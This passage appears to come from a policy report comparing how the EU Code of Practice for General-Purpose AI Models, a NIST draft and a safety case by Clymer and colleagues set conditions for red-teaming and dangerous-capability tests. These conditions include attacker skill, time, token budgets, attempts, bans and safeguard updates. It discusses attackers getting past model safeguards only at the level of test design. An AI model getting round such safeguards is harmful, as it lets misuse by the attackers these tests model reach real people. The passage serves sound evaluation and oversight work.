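If a company expects customers to run its model as a coding agent with internet access, testing it only in a chat window would not be enough, even if the assumed attacker were an amateur. If the attacker were a criminal group that could pay for 50 million tokens per attempt, capping each test attempt at 2.5 million tokens would also be hard to justify.

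Several other provisions of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* affect test conditions:

- **Safeguards.** Under Appendix 3.3, companies must test how well their safeguards work under attack. They must also consider the chance that a safeguard will become more or less effective later.
- **Time and computing.** Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must get enough time, staff and computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. For most risks and methods, at least 20 business days is appropriate.
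- **Access.** The same appendix requires adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Outside testers.** Appendix 3.5 requires independent evaluators with similar resources, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or the company searches and can't find qualified evaluators.
- **Margin for error.** Under Measure 4.1, a company must leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for attackers who get round its safeguards.
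- **Reporting.** Under Measure 7.3, a company must tell the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model's abilities and what resources its testers had. It must also compare the risk with safeguards to the risk from the fully elicited model.

The 20 days cover designing, running and analysing an evaluation, so an attacker may get fewer than 20 days of attempts. Appendix 3 applies only to full risk assessments, such as the one before release. Companies can use lighter tests at other times.

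Under Measure 2.2, companies write their own "appropriate" scenarios, which determine the attackers they must match. A company that assumes a poorly equipped amateur has to match only that amateur. The AI Office can question this choice because it receives the company's report, but the code sets no minimum level of attacker for each kind of risk.

The code also doesn't require an estimate as detailed as the uplift model's. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but under Measure 3.4 the estimate can be a label such as "moderate". Allowing labels is reasonable given how little anyone knows about the inputs, though a label makes it harder to see whether a change in red-team effort should have changed the estimate.

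Some developers already report part of what Appendix 3.2 describes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists examples, including flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in some weapons-related tests.

### What NIST recommends

The NIST draft is voluntary, and its treatment of the red team is closer to the safety case's. Practice 4.2 recommends comparing the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. If the team has less, the developer should compensate, for example by giving it extra access or dividing a hard task into parts. The team should also know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, have an incentive to succeed and have no conflicts of interest.

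That advice about compensation is useful because, as NIST acknowledges, organisations may be unable to reproduce an attacker's resources, time or specialist knowledge, and doing so may be dangerous or unethical. For capability tests, Practice 4.1 advises developers to allow for any remaining gap when they interpret the result. Practice 5.3 suggests a safety margin, larger when the possible harm is more severe or less certain.

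The draft dates from January 2025 and cites an executive order on AI that the US government has since revoked. NIST's newer drafts deal with other parts of testing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives advice on automated tests, which don't involve human attackers, and was open for comment until 31 March 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommends reporting confidence intervals and avoiding claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that helps organisations design their own evaluations and is open for comment until 6 October.

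### What the code and NIST leave open

The table compares the safety case with the code's evaluation rules and NIST's practices on testing and red teaming.

| Test condition | Clymer and colleagues | *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | Better than novices on average | Match the elicitation abilities of relevant misuse actors | Compare with a relevant attacker and compensate for gaps |
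| Pay | Large sums for success, no amount given | No rule for red teams | Incentives for success, no amount given |
| Time | Months if needed, including after release | Usually at least 20 business days for the whole evaluation | Compare with a relevant attacker's |
| Attempts and bans | Add the time lost to each ban | Adapt rate limits, no number given | No number of attempts or method for counting bans |
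| Tools and computing | Anything a novice could use | Match attackers and expected use | Improve prompts and software, and allow for remaining gaps |
| Updates to safeguards during a test | After three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first | No interval given | No interval given |
| Time a filter may take to check an answer | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given |

Neither the code nor NIST's practices explain how to convert an expert's hours into a novice's, or how to price a banned account. Two companies could therefore follow the same guidance and get very different results. One that allowed 25 tries might miss a weakness that the other found with 500, and both could say they had tried to match a realistic attacker.

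A good argument against fixing such numbers in a code is that a limit that looks generous when regulators write it could soon be too low. AISI found that larger token budgets gave little benefit until late 2025, when they began to reveal abilities that smaller budgets missed. The code's requirement to use "state-of-the-art" methods can adapt to such changes, but it leaves companies and the AI Office to argue about what the phrase means for each test.

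In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes a more specific rule that would not need a fixed number. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget customers can set for each call to a model, then run their dangerous-capability tests at that budget. This would stop a developer from testing a model on a small budget and selling it with a large one. The rule would not settle how many calls to allow, and Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent may make hundreds in one task.

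Developers could treat the number of attempts similarly by reporting the success rate after, for example, 1, 10, 100 and 500 tries. If the rate were still rising at the last point, the AI Office would know that more tries would probably raise it further.
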